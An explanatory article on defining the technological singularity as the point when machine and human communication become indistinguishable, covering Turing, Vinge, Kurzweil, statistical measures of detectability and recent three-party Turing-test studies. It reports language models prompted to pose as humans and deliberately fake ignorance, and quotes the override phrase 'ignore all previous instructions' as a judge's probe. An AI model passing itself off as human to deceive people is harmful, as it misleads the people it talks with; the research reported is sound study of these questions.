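# The Technological Singularity Defined by Indistinguishable Machine and Human Communication

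## What is the technological singularity, and how did conversation come to mark it?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence or grows beyond human prediction and control. Definitions vary, and one of the simplest is that the singularity arrives when people can no longer tell a machine's communication from a person's. This indistinguishability criterion is appealing because anyone can hold a conversation and guess whether the other party is a machine, while there is no agreed way to observe intelligence growing beyond human control.

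It matters which event "singularity" refers to, because the candidates are very different. A program that passes for a person would be useful for customer service and fraud, while a machine that designs its own successors, each cleverer than the last, might change nearly everything. A forecast of the first event is little help in predicting the date of the second. Some people now say the singularity has already begun. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", and in October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun that year. Nobody can check these claims without first deciding what would make them true. Altman described the transition as part of "one crazy exponential" with no decisive tipping point, which is little help in identifying a threshold.

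### Von Neumann, Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

In mathematics and physics, a singularity is roughly a point at which some quantity becomes infinite and the usual description breaks down. The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to apply the word to technology, in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam described in print in 1958. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes Ulam's account in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993). They had discussed how accelerating technology and changes in the way people live seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in any familiar form. The account is Ulam's recollection, and it doesn't mention thinking machines. Vinge took von Neumann to mean normal progress rather than the creation of a superhuman mind.

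In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same in turn. Good called this feedback process an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. Good argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought such a machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century.

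Good's argument starts with a machine that is far better than the cleverest person at everything, including designing machines. A machine that only matched a human engineer could do what engineers already do, perhaps faster or in many copies at once, but it is unclear whether that would be enough to set off an intelligence explosion. A machine that matched people only in conversation would be even further from what Good described.

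Vinge named the technological singularity and made the idea famous. According to Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, Vinge introduced the term in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, likening the change to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Just as nobody outside a black hole can see in, a novelist cannot write a realistic story set after the singularity. In his 1993 essay, presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge argued that once minds greater than human ones drive progress, it will speed up and produce still greater minds on a shorter time scale. He drew an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tries things out by letting animals live or die, while people can run the trial in their heads thousands of times faster, and superhuman minds would be faster than people by a similar margin. Vinge said he would be surprised if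 greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

"The superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", Vinge wrote, and he saw four routes to it:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users;
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

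On the last two routes, people become more intelligent, and no machine needs to hold a conversation. Vinge's singularity could therefore happen even if every chatbot were easy to spot. His essay also suggests that a high test score would be a poor sign of the singularity. Vinge guessed that in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence, yet he clearly did not think the singularity had come. The symptoms he expected were the automation of higher and higher-level jobs and the ever faster spread of ideas. He thought the event itself would probably take people by surprise, perhaps even the researchers who caused it.

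A superintelligence, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1997 definition, which Danaylov quotes, is an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from dealing with other people to making original discoveries in science. The definition has to cover many fields because, as AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* points out, a pocket calculator already beats everyone at arithmetic and would otherwise qualify. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar. It means a machine that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though there is no agreed test for it. In the usual account, which Mucci (2024) follows in *What is the technological singularity?*, an explainer for IBM, AGI leads to an intelligence explosion and then to superintelligence. If the indistinguishability criterion corresponds to any stage in this sequence, it corresponds to AGI, before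 the intelligence explosion.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and long-time Google engineer, brought the term to a mass audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and returned to it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The first book, as Danaylov quotes it, defines the singularity as a future period, rather than a single point in time, in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that "human life will be irreversibly transformed", from business models to death. This definition doesn't compare machines with people, and Danaylov remarks that it does not entirely agree with Vinge's. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a sharper complaint in 2007, that Kurzweil extends today's trend lines past the arrival of superhuman intelligence, the point at which Vinge held that prediction fails. Yudkowsky sorted definitions of the singularity into three schools (accelerating change, the event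 horizon and the intelligence explosion), none of which depends on whether a machine sounds like a person, and argued that many of the definitions are incompatible.

### Turing's game and Turing's other prediction

Conversation entered the subject separately, through the British mathematician Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Turing began with the question "Can machines think?" but quickly set it aside. Answering it would require defining "machine" and "think", and if the definitions followed common usage, the answer would have to come from something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with a more clearly worded one based on a party game.

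In Turing's imitation game, a man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who sends both of them written questions and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Typewritten answers hide the players' voices and bodies, so the game draws what Turing called "a fairly sharp line" between physical and intellectual capacities. The interrogator can also ask about almost any subject, and Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge and a chess problem. Later literature mostly drops the man and the woman, and in the usual Turing test a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through text alone.

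In one of the samples, the questioner asks the player to add 34957 to 70764, and after about thirty seconds the player answers 105621, which is too low by a hundred. Turing does not comment on the error, but later in the paper he explains that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose, since flawless arithmetic would give it away. This makes the test a strange marker of the singularity, which in Good's and Vinge's sense consists of what machines do better than people, because the test gives a machine a reason to hide those abilities.

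Turing saw a related difficulty, which was that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is so unlike human thinking that the machine would lose the game. He called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that nobody need worry about it if some machine could play well. The game can therefore provide evidence that a machine thinks, but little evidence that it doesn't.

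The paper also contains a forecast, which people often misremember. Turing believed that in about fifty years programmers could make computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes) play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a right identification after five minutes of questioning. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so even a machine that met the forecast exactly would remain distinguishable from a person. Turing also predicted that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

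Turing gave a much later date for a harder test. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, recounts a BBC radio discussion of January 1952 in which Turing's colleague Max Newman raised the case of a test with "no questions barred". Turing replied that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance. His forecasts were thus around 2000 for the short test, with its 70 per cent figure, and no earlier than 2052 for the open one. In neither did he mention machines that overtake people. He also said in the broadcast that he did not want to define thinking and saw no need for people to agree on a definition.

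Turing made that prediction separately, in *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951), a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester. He considered what would follow once machines had begun to think, and Danaylov quotes his answer: "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers." Turing added that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Within about two years, he had described both a machine that passes for human and one that surpasses humans, but he did not present the first as the definition of the second. Danaylov counts Turing among the definers of the singularity for the lecture, without mentioning the imitation game.

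### Kurzweil's two dates

Kurzweil has paired the Turing test with the singularity more than anyone else, but he dates them sixteen years apart. In a statement in Futurism's *Kurzweil's Predictions*, he gave 2029 as the date he has consistently predicted for an AI to pass a valid Turing test "and therefore achieve human levels of intelligence". He put the singularity in 2045, when he expects people to raise their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with the AI they have built. *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* (2017), on his own site, the Kurzweil Library, repeats both dates.

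Kurzweil has kept to both dates. Discussing the 2024 book on the radio programme Science Friday, he stood by 2029 for the test, though he said it would probably come sooner, and said of 2045 that he was "sticking with that prediction". He also made a bet on the earlier date with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. In Worth's *The Evolution Revolution*, he called these his "two key dates" and explained the first as the time when computers will understand language at human levels, which he thinks takes the full range of human intelligence. In his view, a machine could not pass a valid test with "cute natural language processing tricks". The word "valid" matters because Turing had been willing to let the machine use "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like".

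The two events are far apart. A billionfold increase is about thirty doublings, whatever it would mean to double intelligence. If the count starts from human level in 2029 (Kurzweil's statement does not fix a starting point), all of that growth comes after the test is passed, and finishing by 2045 means one doubling roughly every six and a half months for sixteen years.

Newspapers and websites have often treated human-level AI and the singularity as the same event. In an interview at the SXSW conference in Texas, Kurzweil said, "By 2029, computers will have human-level intelligence." The Independent's *The singularity* reported from the interview that the technological singularity "will happen in 2029". BGR's *Ray Kurzweil predicts computers will be as smart as humans in 12 years* (2017) quoted him correctly but then said the event was known as "the Singularity". Similarly, when the computer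 scientist Ben Goertzel forecast human-level AI within three to eight years, which might then lead to superintelligence, Live Science's headline was *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'*. The World Economic Forum's *Humans are unpredictable and unique, and robots sound exactly like us* (April 2017) avoids this mistake. It gives 2029 as Kurzweil's year for bots that will be "indistinguishable from humans" and does not call this the singularity.

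Judging from these reports, the criterion could have come from combining two claims, although nobody seems to have documented its history. Kurzweil equates passing a valid Turing test with human-level intelligence, and journalists equate human-level intelligence with the singularity. Together, these claims make the singularity the day a machine passes for a person, which neither Kurzweil nor Turing said. Both claims are open to challenge. AI Myths rejects the first on the ground that a program could be very good at deceiving testers and at little else.

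The harm done by the second equation depends on how quickly superhuman machines would follow human-level ones. Vinge wrote that if people can create human equivalence in a machine at all, there is "little doubt" that they can construct something more intelligent shortly afterwards. If he is right, a paper that confuses the two events gets the date only slightly wrong, and a machine of truly human ability would be a last warning. On Kurzweil's timetable, the error is sixteen years. If human-level machines do not lead to runaway growth at all, the singularity in the headline will never happen.

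### Who defines the singularity by likeness to people?

The definition of the singularity as the point when machine and human communication become indistinguishable appears to have no canonical scholarly source. Von Neumann, Good, Vinge and Kurzweil did not define it that way, and neither did anyone else on Danaylov's list, which runs from an 1847 complaint about mechanical calculators to the bloggers of the 2000s. The closest is Danaylov's own remark that he sometimes defines the singularity as what is likely to happen "right at or shortly after the birth of strong artificial intelligence". This ties the singularity's timing to machines matching human intelligence and does not mention conversation.

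A line in Kurzweil's 2005 book, quoted in TechRadar's *When will Singularity happen*, comes closer in wording: "There will be no distinction, post-Singularity, between human and machine". But the sentence describes the world after the singularity, and it continues with the merging of physical and virtual reality. Kurzweil expects the distinction to vanish because people and machines will have combined, which is a much stranger prediction than a chatbot that converses well.

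Reference pages mostly describe the singularity as machines overtaking human intelligence. EBSCO's *Technological singularity* says Kurzweil defined it in 2005 as the moment when machine intelligence "exceeds that of human intelligence", which simplifies his published definition but still requires more than equality. Mucci's IBM page, dated 7 June 2024, defines the singularity as technological growth that becomes "uncontrollable and irreversible". However, its history section opens with Turing's 1950 paper and behaviour "indistinguishable from that of a human", and credits the research that followed with "potentially steering us closer to the reality of a singularity". A hurried reader could easily conclude that passing Turing's test marks the singularity.

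Companies and trade writers have gone further. In December 2022 the translation company Translated (2022) announced that it had measured the speed of approach to the singularity, which it described as "the point in time at which AI will equal human intelligence". This definition requires only equality and doesn't mention machines overtaking humans or humans losing control. The company's evidence was narrower, since it measured the time professional translators spend correcting machine output. *The Speed of Progress Towards Singularity in AI* (2022), a press release Translated issued the same month, also uses a narrower definition, in which "the singularity in translation" is the point at which the best translators spend no more time correcting a machine's work than a colleague's. To get from this to AI in general, the company relied on a belief it attributed to many AI researchers, that solving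 translation is equivalent to producing AGI.

The closest match to this criterion is in a magazine for the language industry. In *AI, Singularity, and us Humans*, Espinosa asks how people will know that the singularity has occurred and answers, "Most likely by the Turing test", which he describes as a measure of behaviour "indistinguishable from a human". But he defines the singularity as the point when AI has become self-aware and surpassed human intelligence, and uses the test only as a sign of it. That sign can mislead, because a machine might pass without being self-aware or superior to anyone. Defining the singularity as indistinguishability avoids this problem, but anyone who does so has to show that something important follows when a machine meets the definition. Espinosa seems to recognise the ordinary test's weakness, since he proposes a special "AI singularity" version with complex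 and advanced tasks that only a self-aware AI could complete. He does not say what those tasks are, who would judge them or how long the judges would have.

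## What would make machine communication indistinguishable from human communication?

The word "indistinguishable" has no definite meaning without the details that Espinosa left open. A machine can be indistinguishable from a certain group of people, to a certain judge, over a certain channel, in an exchange of a certain length, and within a certain error rate. Changing any of these, or the machine's instructions, can turn a pass into a fail.

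*A Statistical Turing Test for Generative Models* (Helm, Priebe and Yang, 2023) defines a machine as undetectable only in a particular context. The context specifies the kind of content, the human source, the share of content that is machine-made, how heavily each type of mistake counts, the features a judge looks at and the decision rules the judge can choose from. The 2023 paper's score runs from 0, when the best available rule does no better than guessing, to 1, when it makes no mistakes. In tests on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, the score varied with both the rule and the type of content. On short stories, a rule based on how predictable the words were scored 0.63, or a little over 80% right, while a rule that compared each story with slightly altered copies of itself scored 0.16, or 58% right. On answers to medical questions, the first rule scored 0.31, or about two-thirds right.

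### Changing one setting at a time

It is not obvious what counts as the machine. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that a model's output depends on its version, prompt, settings and any later editing. The same model might do well when told to play a bored student, but will fail at once as a chatbot that admits to being an AI when asked.

The comparison group matters just as much, and Schnell argues that there is no single, standard distribution of human writing. He describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the figure fell to 11.6%. The detectors seem to have relied on how predictable the text was, and people writing in a second language often use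 a narrower range of words. A machine's writing could therefore be harder to distinguish from a language student's than from a novelist's.

It is also unclear whether the machine has to match one person or people in general. Given enough time, a judge could tell almost any two people apart, so if the machine had to match a named individual, other people would fail the test too. The usual tests require only that the machine give the kinds of answers people give, about as often as people give them, and the judge doesn't know who the human partner is. A machine that played the same character every time would eventually fail even these tests, because judges who compared their conversations would recognise it.

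Judges also differ in what they can detect. Turing's forecast was about an average interrogator, but someone who knows which mistakes language models make will ask different questions, and a computer program can count statistical traces that no reader would notice. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) used 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. A machine could pass with people and fail with programs, so the criterion needs to specify who or what is judging.

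A phone call carries both words and a voice, and removing the voice cannot make machines easier to tell apart from people. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) includes the general rule that the distance between two distributions cannot grow when the same fixed procedure simplifies every sample. Words that reveal a machine in a text chat would therefore also reveal it on the phone, but a machine that passes by text might still have a voice that reveals it.

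Length works in a similar way. As Schnell explains, a longer text contains everything in the shorter one, so the best possible judge cannot do worse with it, though a real judge might do worse after getting tired or growing fond of the machine. Live questioning also has an advantage over reading a finished text, because the judge can base each question on the last answer and ask more about anything odd.

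Defining indistinguishability also requires deciding how many mistakes a judge must make before the two count as indistinguishable, and that depends on how common machines are. Schnell imagines a detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and clears 95% of human ones. If AI wrote half of all essays, 95% of the flagged essays would be AI work. If AI wrote only 1% of them, the same detector would flag about 95 essays written by AI and 495 written by people out of every 10,000, so only 16% of the flagged essays would be AI work. Most Turing tests avoid this complication by making human and machine equally likely.

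Pushing these settings to opposite extremes gives a weak and a strong reading of the criterion, though neither label is standard. On the weak reading, machine communication becomes indistinguishable when ordinary judges cannot tell machine from human in a short, limited exchange, such as five minutes of typed small talk. On the strong reading, it becomes indistinguishable only when no judge can tell them apart, however expert, with unlimited time and any topic. A machine that meets the strong reading also meets the weak one, since an expert with unlimited time could use any method that a beginner could use in five minutes, but the reverse does not follow. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) contains a formal version of this idea, in which two distributions are indistinguishable "up to" a family of tests if no test in the family separates them by more than a set amount. In these terms,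 the weak reading allows only the tests that ordinary people would think of in a few minutes, while the strong reading allows every possible test.

Many real tests fall between the two readings, which is one reason people disagree about the results. Rao (2026), in *AI has passed the Turing test*, reported that two language models had passed, while Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, noted that some people still believe no language model has.

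### The best possible judge

Suppose that a judge is equally likely to face a person or a machine, and ends up with a transcript of the conversation. Some transcripts are likelier to come from a person and others from the machine. An ideal judge would know both sets of probabilities and always name the likelier source. Schnell sets out the standard result, which is that this judge is right with probability

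1/2 + d/2

where d is the total variation distance between the two distributions of transcripts. To calculate d, take every possible transcript, find the gap between its probability when the partner is a person and its probability when the partner is the machine, add up all the gaps and halve the total. The distance is 0 if the machine produces every transcript exactly as often as people do, and 1 if no transcript could come from both.

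The formula comes from counting the judge's mistakes. If people produce a certain transcript three times in a million and the machine produces it once in a million, the judge says "human" and is wrong whenever the machine produced it. The errors for each transcript therefore come from the source with the smaller probability. Adding up these smaller probabilities gives the overlap between the two distributions, which equals 1 − d. Each source is the true one half of the time, so the judge is wrong with probability (1 − d)/2 and right the rest of the time. No judge can do better, because a transcript in the overlap could have come from either source.

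More intuitively, d is the advantage of the best possible test. If some turn of phrase appears in 30% of machine transcripts and 10% of human ones, d is at least 0.2, whatever else the transcripts contain.

Now suppose a machine writes exactly as people do except for one slight habit, such as opening a message by agreeing with the other person. The habit appears in 55% of the machine's messages and 45% of human ones, independently from one message to the next. A judge who sees one message and answers "machine" if it has the habit will be right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. With more messages, each one that has the habit multiplies the odds that the writer is a machine by 55/45, and each one without it divides the odds by the same amount. The best rule is therefore to answer "machine" if more than half of the messages have the habit.

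| Messages seen | Judge is right | Distance d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.10 |
| 25 | about 69% | about 0.39 |
| 101 | about 84% | about 0.69 |
| about 270 | 95% | 0.90 |

The same machine can pass a short test and fail a long one. If passing means that judges identify the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time, as Turing proposed, it would pass after 25 messages and fail after 101. A three-party test, in which the judge questions a person and a machine together and must say which is the human, would be harder for the machine to pass. Comparing 25 messages from each would raise the judge's accuracy from about 69% to about 76%.

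These figures depend on the messages being independent. Suppose instead that each partner either shows the habit in every message or never shows it, and that 55% of the machine's characters and 45% of people have it. The first message then contains all the evidence, and the judge's accuracy stays at 55% however long the conversation lasts. Schnell notes that longer texts need not drive the error to zero without further assumptions. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) makes one such assumption, that long texts consist of independent pieces. In its proof, the chance of error falls exponentially with the number of pieces, though more slowly if the machine's text has a larger human-like component. Real conversations probably fall between fully repetitive and fully independent messages, because one person's messages resemble each other,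 but a judge who runs out of evidence on one subject can change to another.

Schnell extends the formula to live questioning of this kind. Each strategy for choosing questions produces its own pair of distributions, and therefore its own d, and the best strategy maximizes d. The strong reading requires d to stay at zero, or extremely close to it, for every strategy and every length of conversation. This is a very demanding standard. If the habit appeared in 50.5% of machine messages and 49.5% of human ones, again independently, nobody would notice it in a five-minute chat, but a patient judge could still reach 95% accuracy after about 27,000 messages.

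### Passing means failing to find a difference

An experiment can show that judges can tell a machine from people, but it can't directly show that nobody could. When a machine passes, the experimenters have looked for a difference and not found one, but they may not have looked hard enough.

If judges are really right 55% of the time, an experiment with 100 tests has only about a 13% chance of detecting the difference from 50% at the usual 5% significance threshold. It would take roughly 780 tests to have an 80% chance. A small experiment is therefore easier for a machine to pass than a large one, which gives anyone who hopes to announce a pass a reason to run fewer tests. It is better to decide in advance how close to 50% is close enough, and then run enough tests to rule out anything further away. Even if judges are right in exactly 50 tests out of 100, their true accuracy could plausibly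 be anywhere from about 40% to 60%.

A large experiment can also mislead if its judges are careless or don't know what to ask. It needs a control, a machine that competent judges should catch. One obvious choice is ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turned its users' statements back into questions. If the judges nearly always catch ELIZA but do no better than chance against a new model, the result is at least some evidence about the model. If they mistake ELIZA for a human too, they would probably have missed almost anything. But ELIZA is easy to catch, so a machine with a small, known flaw would better test whether judges can find subtle differences.

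A machine that fools judges too often is also distinguishable from people. The win rate is the share of three-party tests in which the judge picks the machine as the human, and guessing would give 50%. If a machine's win rate is 70%, judges are detecting a real difference between the machine and people but misreading it as a sign of humanity. Anyone who knew this could reverse the judges' answers and be right 70% of the time.

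### The Kurzweil–Kapor rules

The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor produced an unusually detailed attempt at a strict test. Kurzweil wrote the rules in consultation with Kapor. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) presents them and notes that Turing had not specified how long the questioning should last or how sophisticated the judges should be. A committee with one member from each side and a neutral third chooses three judges and three human foils, who compete with the computer to seem human. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation.

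Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text message for two hours. A single trial therefore takes eight hours per judge and 24 hours across all judges, and a session has at least three trials. Both the foils and the computer may invent their life stories.

The computer must meet two conditions. First, at least two of the three judges must say that it is human. Second, each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or beat those of at least two of the three foils. The second condition keeps the computer from passing just because gullible judges call everyone human.

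Two hours of questioning is a far harder test than Turing's five minutes, but three judges are very few. If each judge had a 50% chance of identifying the computer, twice the chance of a random guess, the computer would still meet the first condition by fooling at least two judges in half of all trials. A perfect imitator would be no more likely than any foil to finish in the top half of the rankings, so, ignoring ties, it would fail about half of its trials. One trial is therefore weak evidence either way. More trials would help, but the rules do not specify how many the computer has to pass.

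The test also falls short of the strong reading because it uses only text and the judges need no expertise in AI, although Kapor assumes "a smart judge bent on exposing it" in Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), *Bet 1*. Its definition of a human covers only people whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machine intelligence, including by "the use of an external computer". Read literally, this could exclude a human foil who relies on a chatbot at work, and by 2029 it may be hard to find foils who don't.

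As of April 2026, the bet's page recorded no outcome. The $20,000 stakes will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. According to the page for the prediction market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation, the non-profit that administers the bet, can settle it. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) recounts that when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman was said to have passed that year, Kurzweil found it lacking, posted a transcript and expected a long period of dubious claims, even though a genuine pass would have won him the bet.

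### What forecasters expect

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, calls its own test "long, informed, adversarial". The conversation must last at least two hours. All judges and human participants must have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. The judges must try their best to identify the machine, and the human participants must try their best to show that they are human.

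This test is stricter than the Kurzweil–Kapor test about who takes part, but its pass mark is low. At least half of the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. If there are five participants, half the judges only have to rate the AI as more human than one of them. The AI would still pass if the other half all correctly identified it as the machine, even though a judge guessing at random would have only a one in six chance of picking it. By the distance formula, such a machine is easy to distinguish from people, so a headline about experts failing a two-hour test could be misleading.

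The median forecast in Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was 10 May 2029 as of October 2025, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked Metaculus users about the bet itself, and in October 2025 they gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave it a 54% chance in June 2026.

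The bet depends not only on what machines can do, but also on whether anyone trains one to pass the test and whether the test takes place. In the comments on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market about a similar test, one trader doubted that anyone would train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test requires. Another suggested that one side would most likely concede without a test. A low forecast could therefore mean that companies have no reason to build an AI that poses as a human, even if they could.

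Metaculus also includes Turing tests in its definitions of general AI. In October 2026, its median forecast for the first "weakly general" system, which must pass a text-only test, was September 2027. The median for a fully general system, which must pass a two-hour adversarial test with images and audio as well as text, was November 2030. The harder test can explain only part of this three-year gap, since the second definition also has other stricter requirements.

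## Have machines already passed as human in conversation?

Machines have begun to pass tests much shorter than the two-hour ones forecasters are waiting for. The main evidence comes from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who did the work at the University of California San Diego. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), a preprint released in March 2025, reported their first results. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the full version published in a journal in May 2026, added a longer experiment and has a more cautious title.

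### Earlier claims

In 2014, the organisers of a contest at the Royal Society in London announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test by convincing a third of its judges that it was human in five-minute chats. The boy's age and nationality provided an excuse for the chatbot's odd English and gaps in knowledge. The organisers took their 30% pass mark from Turing's forecast about the year 2000, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this forecast was separate from his criterion.

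Large language models made it harder to dismiss claims that a machine had passed as human. *Who are you?* describes a game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. They guessed correctly in 68% of games overall, but in only 60% of games against a machine. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) gave judges five minutes with a single partner. The judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, 22% of the time.

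The judges could detect some difference between the machine that scored 54% and real people, whom they called human more often. In a test with one partner, a judge can call everybody human, so a machine's score means little without the score for people. In another experiment by Jones and Bergen, GPT-4 with its best prompt was judged human 49.7% of the time, compared with 66% for people. If half of the partners were machines, judges who answered at those rates would be right about 58% of the time.

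A three-party test mostly avoids this problem because the judge has to choose between the two partners. It is also harder for the machine, which is compared with a real person instead of the judge's idea of one. Jones and Bergen report that judges correctly identified the machine more than 90% of the time in three-party tests of older language models.

### Jones and Bergen's three-party test

Jones and Bergen ran their five-minute experiment twice, first with 126 undergraduates at their university and then with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human another judge had to identify. On a split screen, the judge exchanged typed messages of up to 300 characters with a person and a machine at the same time. The software delayed the machine's replies according to the length of the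 messages, so instant answers would not give it away. At the end of each round, the judge picked the human, rated their confidence and gave a reason, but did not find out whether they were right.

The results cover 1,023 games. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and had eight messages, so a typical judge probably saw about four answers from each partner.

The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4o and newer GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA as a control. All three language models received a short prompt with instructions to convince the interrogator in a Turing test that they were human. The prompt also included the rules, some recent news, and facts that the human participants would know, such as their pay or the courses on offer. In other games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa received a longer "persona" prompt with instructions to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses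 slang. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt and these two models after trying five prompts and seven models in a preliminary study.

The table gives the win rates. The last column comes from a later experiment with longer chats.

| Machine | Students, 5 min | Online, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Online, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
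| LLaMa, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa, short prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 beat the real person in nearly three out of four games. LLaMa's 56% win rate did not differ significantly from chance. With the short prompt, GPT-4.5 won half as often and did not do significantly better than ELIZA, a program about sixty years older, in either group.

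The students were better judges, picking the human in 61% of their games across all the machines, compared with 47% for the online participants. Students could ask about campus life, which a fellow student would know and a machine might not, and they asked more logic and maths questions. But they did better than the online group with all but one type of question, so the questions alone cannot explain the gap. Shared knowledge helped them little against GPT-4.5 with a persona, which still won 69% of its games with them.

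LLaMa's pass with the students is less convincing. They identified the human in 59 of 108 games (55%), so their true accuracy could plausibly be from about 45% to 64%. A larger experiment might have shown that students can tell LLaMa from other students.

ELIZA's 23% also needs some explanation, since an attentive judge should have caught it almost every time. If all its wins came from judges who guessed blindly, about 46% of the verdicts in its games were guesses. Some judges did have reasons, though. One chose ELIZA because "I don't think AI would be so rude." Careless guessing moves a win rate towards 50%, so it might help to explain LLaMa's 56%, but it can't raise GPT-4.5's to 73%.

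### What the judges asked

Turing's sample questions were about poetry, arithmetic and chess, but Jones and Bergen's judges mostly made small talk. In 61% of games they asked about personal details such as the other party's day or job, and in 50% they probed opinions, emotions, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

Judges did worst when they asked common questions about the weather or human experiences, perhaps because people have written so much about these subjects that a language model has many examples to imitate. They did best when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message like "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to make a model disregard its orders. Few judges tried either. Jones and Bergen caution that skilful judges may simply have been more likely to think of these tricks, so the tricks may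 not explain their success.

The reasons judges gave show a similar mismatch. The most frequent was linguistic style (27%), such as a typo or a casual phrase, followed by the flow of the conversation (23%). Verdicts were most often right when the judge had noticed how a partner dealt with questions, for example by always asking one back, or that a partner didn't know something. One judge reasoned that a partner had to be human because any AI would have known the answer. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the successful models won by making mistakes as a person would. Modern models have to fake ignorance about nearly everything, which goes beyond the fake arithmetic errors Turing expected.

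### Being picked too often

A perfect imitator would win about half the time, so GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% suggests that the judges noticed a real difference and misread it. Jones and Bergen reply to this objection that people would differ from one another in the same way. If two humans competed, the one with the livelier or more typical manner might win most of the time, and nobody would conclude that the winner was a machine. A model can seem more human than most people, just as it can write better poems than they can. They add that the human participants might have matched GPT-4.5 if told to act like an introverted 19-year-old and use slang.

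This is a good reply to anyone who says that GPT-4.5 fell outside the human range, since a single unusually convincing person might also have won 73% of the time. But falling within that range would not make GPT-4.5 indistinguishable from people in general. Its persona prompt gave it much the same character in every game, which judges could learn to recognise, while its rivals were a varied group of students and online workers. As Jones and Bergen say, the win rate measures how well a machine fits the judges' expectations, and those expectations could change quickly once people learn that software sometimes poses as an introverted young person who uses slang.

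### Would longer chats catch the machine?

Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new online participants, who had to talk for a full 15 minutes instead of five. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. Across 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation, GPT-5 won 59% and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%. GPT-5's result was only marginally above chance. Jones and Bergen conclude that time pressure does not explain the original results.

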